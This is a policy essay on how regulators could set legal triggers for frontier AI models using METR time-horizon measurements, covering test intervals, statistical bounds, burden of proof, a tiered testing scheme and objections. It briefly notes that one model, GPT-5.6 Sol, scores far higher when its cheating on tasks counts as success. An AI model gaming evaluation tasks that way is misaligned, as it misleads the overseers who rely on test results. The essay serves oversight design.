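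In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the trend more than the latest point, since it hardly matters whether a model's time horizon is 12 or 16 hours. This is good advice for planning, but a legal trigger has to give a yes or no for a particular model. The slope is more useful for deciding how much margin to leave between tests.

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) in *m* months. If *d* is 3.6, they grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. A regulator that tests a developer's best model every six months, and wants no successor with a horizon above 16 hours to go untested, must therefore act when the tested model's horizon reaches 16/3.2, or 5 hours.

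| Time between tests | Growth to allow for | Horizon at which to act | Opus 4.6 results that fire the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.2 times | 5.0 hours | Lower bound, central estimate and upper bound |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 9.0 hours | Central estimate and upper bound |
| One month | 1.2 times | 13.2 hours | Upper bound |
| A test of every new model before use | None | 16 hours | Upper bound |

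With tests every six months, the choice of bound doesn't matter, because even the lower bound of 5.3 hours is above 5 hours. The doubling time is also uncertain. At the fast end of METR's interval, 2.1 months, horizons would grow about sevenfold in six months, and the regulator would have to act at 2.2 hours. GPT-5, at 3.6 hours, would already have passed that threshold. Testing every new model removes the need for most of this margin, though a better scaffold can still improve an old model between tests.

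### Choosing the bound and the burden of proof

The right bound depends on what the trigger leads to. A further check is worthwhile when the probability that the model is above the line exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the check and *L* is the expected harm it would prevent if the model is above the line. If the check costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million in expected harm, any probability above 5% justifies it, so Opus 4.6's 37% is clearly enough. If the trigger instead stopped all use of the model at a cost of $500 million, 37% would be enough only if the expected harm were above about $1.35 billion.

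Using the upper bound also gives developers a reason to measure well. A small, noisy test produces a wide interval, which makes the trigger more likely to fire, and the developer can narrow the interval by running more tasks. A rule based on the lower bound would reward poor measurement. The regulator still has to prevent developers from using lenient statistical assumptions to narrow the interval artificially.

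The burden of proof could follow the EU's treatment of compute. A model whose upper bound exceeds the line would count as above it unless the developer could show otherwise. It makes sense to put this burden on the developer because it has the model, the records and the staff. For a ban or a recall, the government should have to give its own reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal to someone outside both organisations.

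A legal text would also have to specify the task suite, the scaffold, the success rate and how to score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below this threshold if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. The type of task matters just as much. In March, Cotra guessed that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, while the best measured figure on METR's suite was 12 hours.

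A 16-hour threshold was a bad choice even in February, because METR's task suite became unreliable at about that length. A threshold of 4 or 5 hours would have been easier to measure. Neither would separate the leading models of December 2026. At the 3.6-month doubling time, a 12-hour time horizon grows to about 82 hours in ten months, so these thresholds are now useful mainly for smaller developers and cheaper models. For the strongest models, a regulator needs harder tasks and evidence from inside the company.

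### A tiered design

The early signals are cheap but unreliable, so governments can best use them to decide which models get an expensive check. The costs below are illustrative.

| Stage | What starts it | What follows | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or training on the answers of a model above it | Registration and automated tests | $10,000 |
| 2 | A horizon whose upper bound passes the line, success on half of the replication tests, a new tool for irreversible actions, or a serious incident | Four weeks of outside testing, with access to the model's reasoning and a version with few safeguards | $500,000 |
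| 3 | Stage 2 finds no upper limit on a dangerous ability, or AI may be doubling the pace of the developer's research | A written safety argument and independent inspection of internal records | $3 million |

If 40 models a year enter stage 1, ten reach stage 2 and two reach stage 3, the total cost is $11.4 million. Putting all 40 through every stage would cost about $140 million. The saving depends on stage 1 catching the right models, so the regulator should also send stage 2 three models chosen at random from the 30 that stage 1 cleared. This adds $1.5 million and helps the regulator estimate how often stage 1 misses a model that needs further checks.

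Any one signal should be enough to move a model to stage 2, because a developer would then have to game every signal to avoid it. This rule causes more false alarms. If each of five independent signals wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, together they will flag 23% of them. That rate is tolerable when a false alarm leads to a month of testing. Long-term restrictions should require evidence from stage 3, although a regulator may need to impose a short emergency pause after a serious incident.

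Internal deployment needs its own triggers for these stages. The developer could run stage 1 before giving a model to most of its staff, and stage 2 before letting agents change training code without approval. The thresholds should also expire unless someone renews them. Otherwise they may stay in place after most ordinary models have exceeded them, as happened with the threshold of 10^25 operations.

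### Objections and replies

Cost is a serious objection for small companies. A $500,000 test is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. SB 53 addresses this with a $500 million revenue threshold, which is simple to check but does not measure what a model can do. In the tiered design, a small company with a weak model pays $10,000 at most. A small company with a very capable model would still face the larger bill, and publicly funding the test would be better than exempting the company.

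Governments also have limited staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took two and a half people about eleven weeks. If the EU unit spent a third of its time on similar work, it could do roughly 20 such assessments a year, enough to cover the leading developers if the staff have the right skills and access. Outside help is also risky because METR, which gives technical assistance to the AI Office, has partnered with several of the companies the Office regulates. The regulator therefore needs some evaluators whose access doesn't depend on developers' goodwill.

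The innovation objection is about delay and uncertainty as well as money. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international AI rules on these grounds, while the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argues that regulation builds the trust innovation depends on. Neither claim is easy to test, but a government can reduce the delay by exempting models similar to ones already judged safe and by setting deadlines for its own decisions. The EU Code includes such an exemption. It also lets a developer acting in good faith release a model with an interim report and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Published triggers would probably cause less uncertainty than unannounced export controls, because developers could plan their tests around the triggers.

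The hardest objection to answer is that measurement is weak, so a law may set a threshold that later turns out to mean little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* defends starting with transparency and using the evidence to design later rules. This avoids writing a bad threshold into law, but a government that can only collect reports can't check the most important ones.

A measurement too noisy to justify a ban can still justify another test, as the 37% calculation shows. When the measurement fails, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, governments should treat the trigger as met. If a failed measurement counted as a pass, developers would benefit from models that are hard to test.
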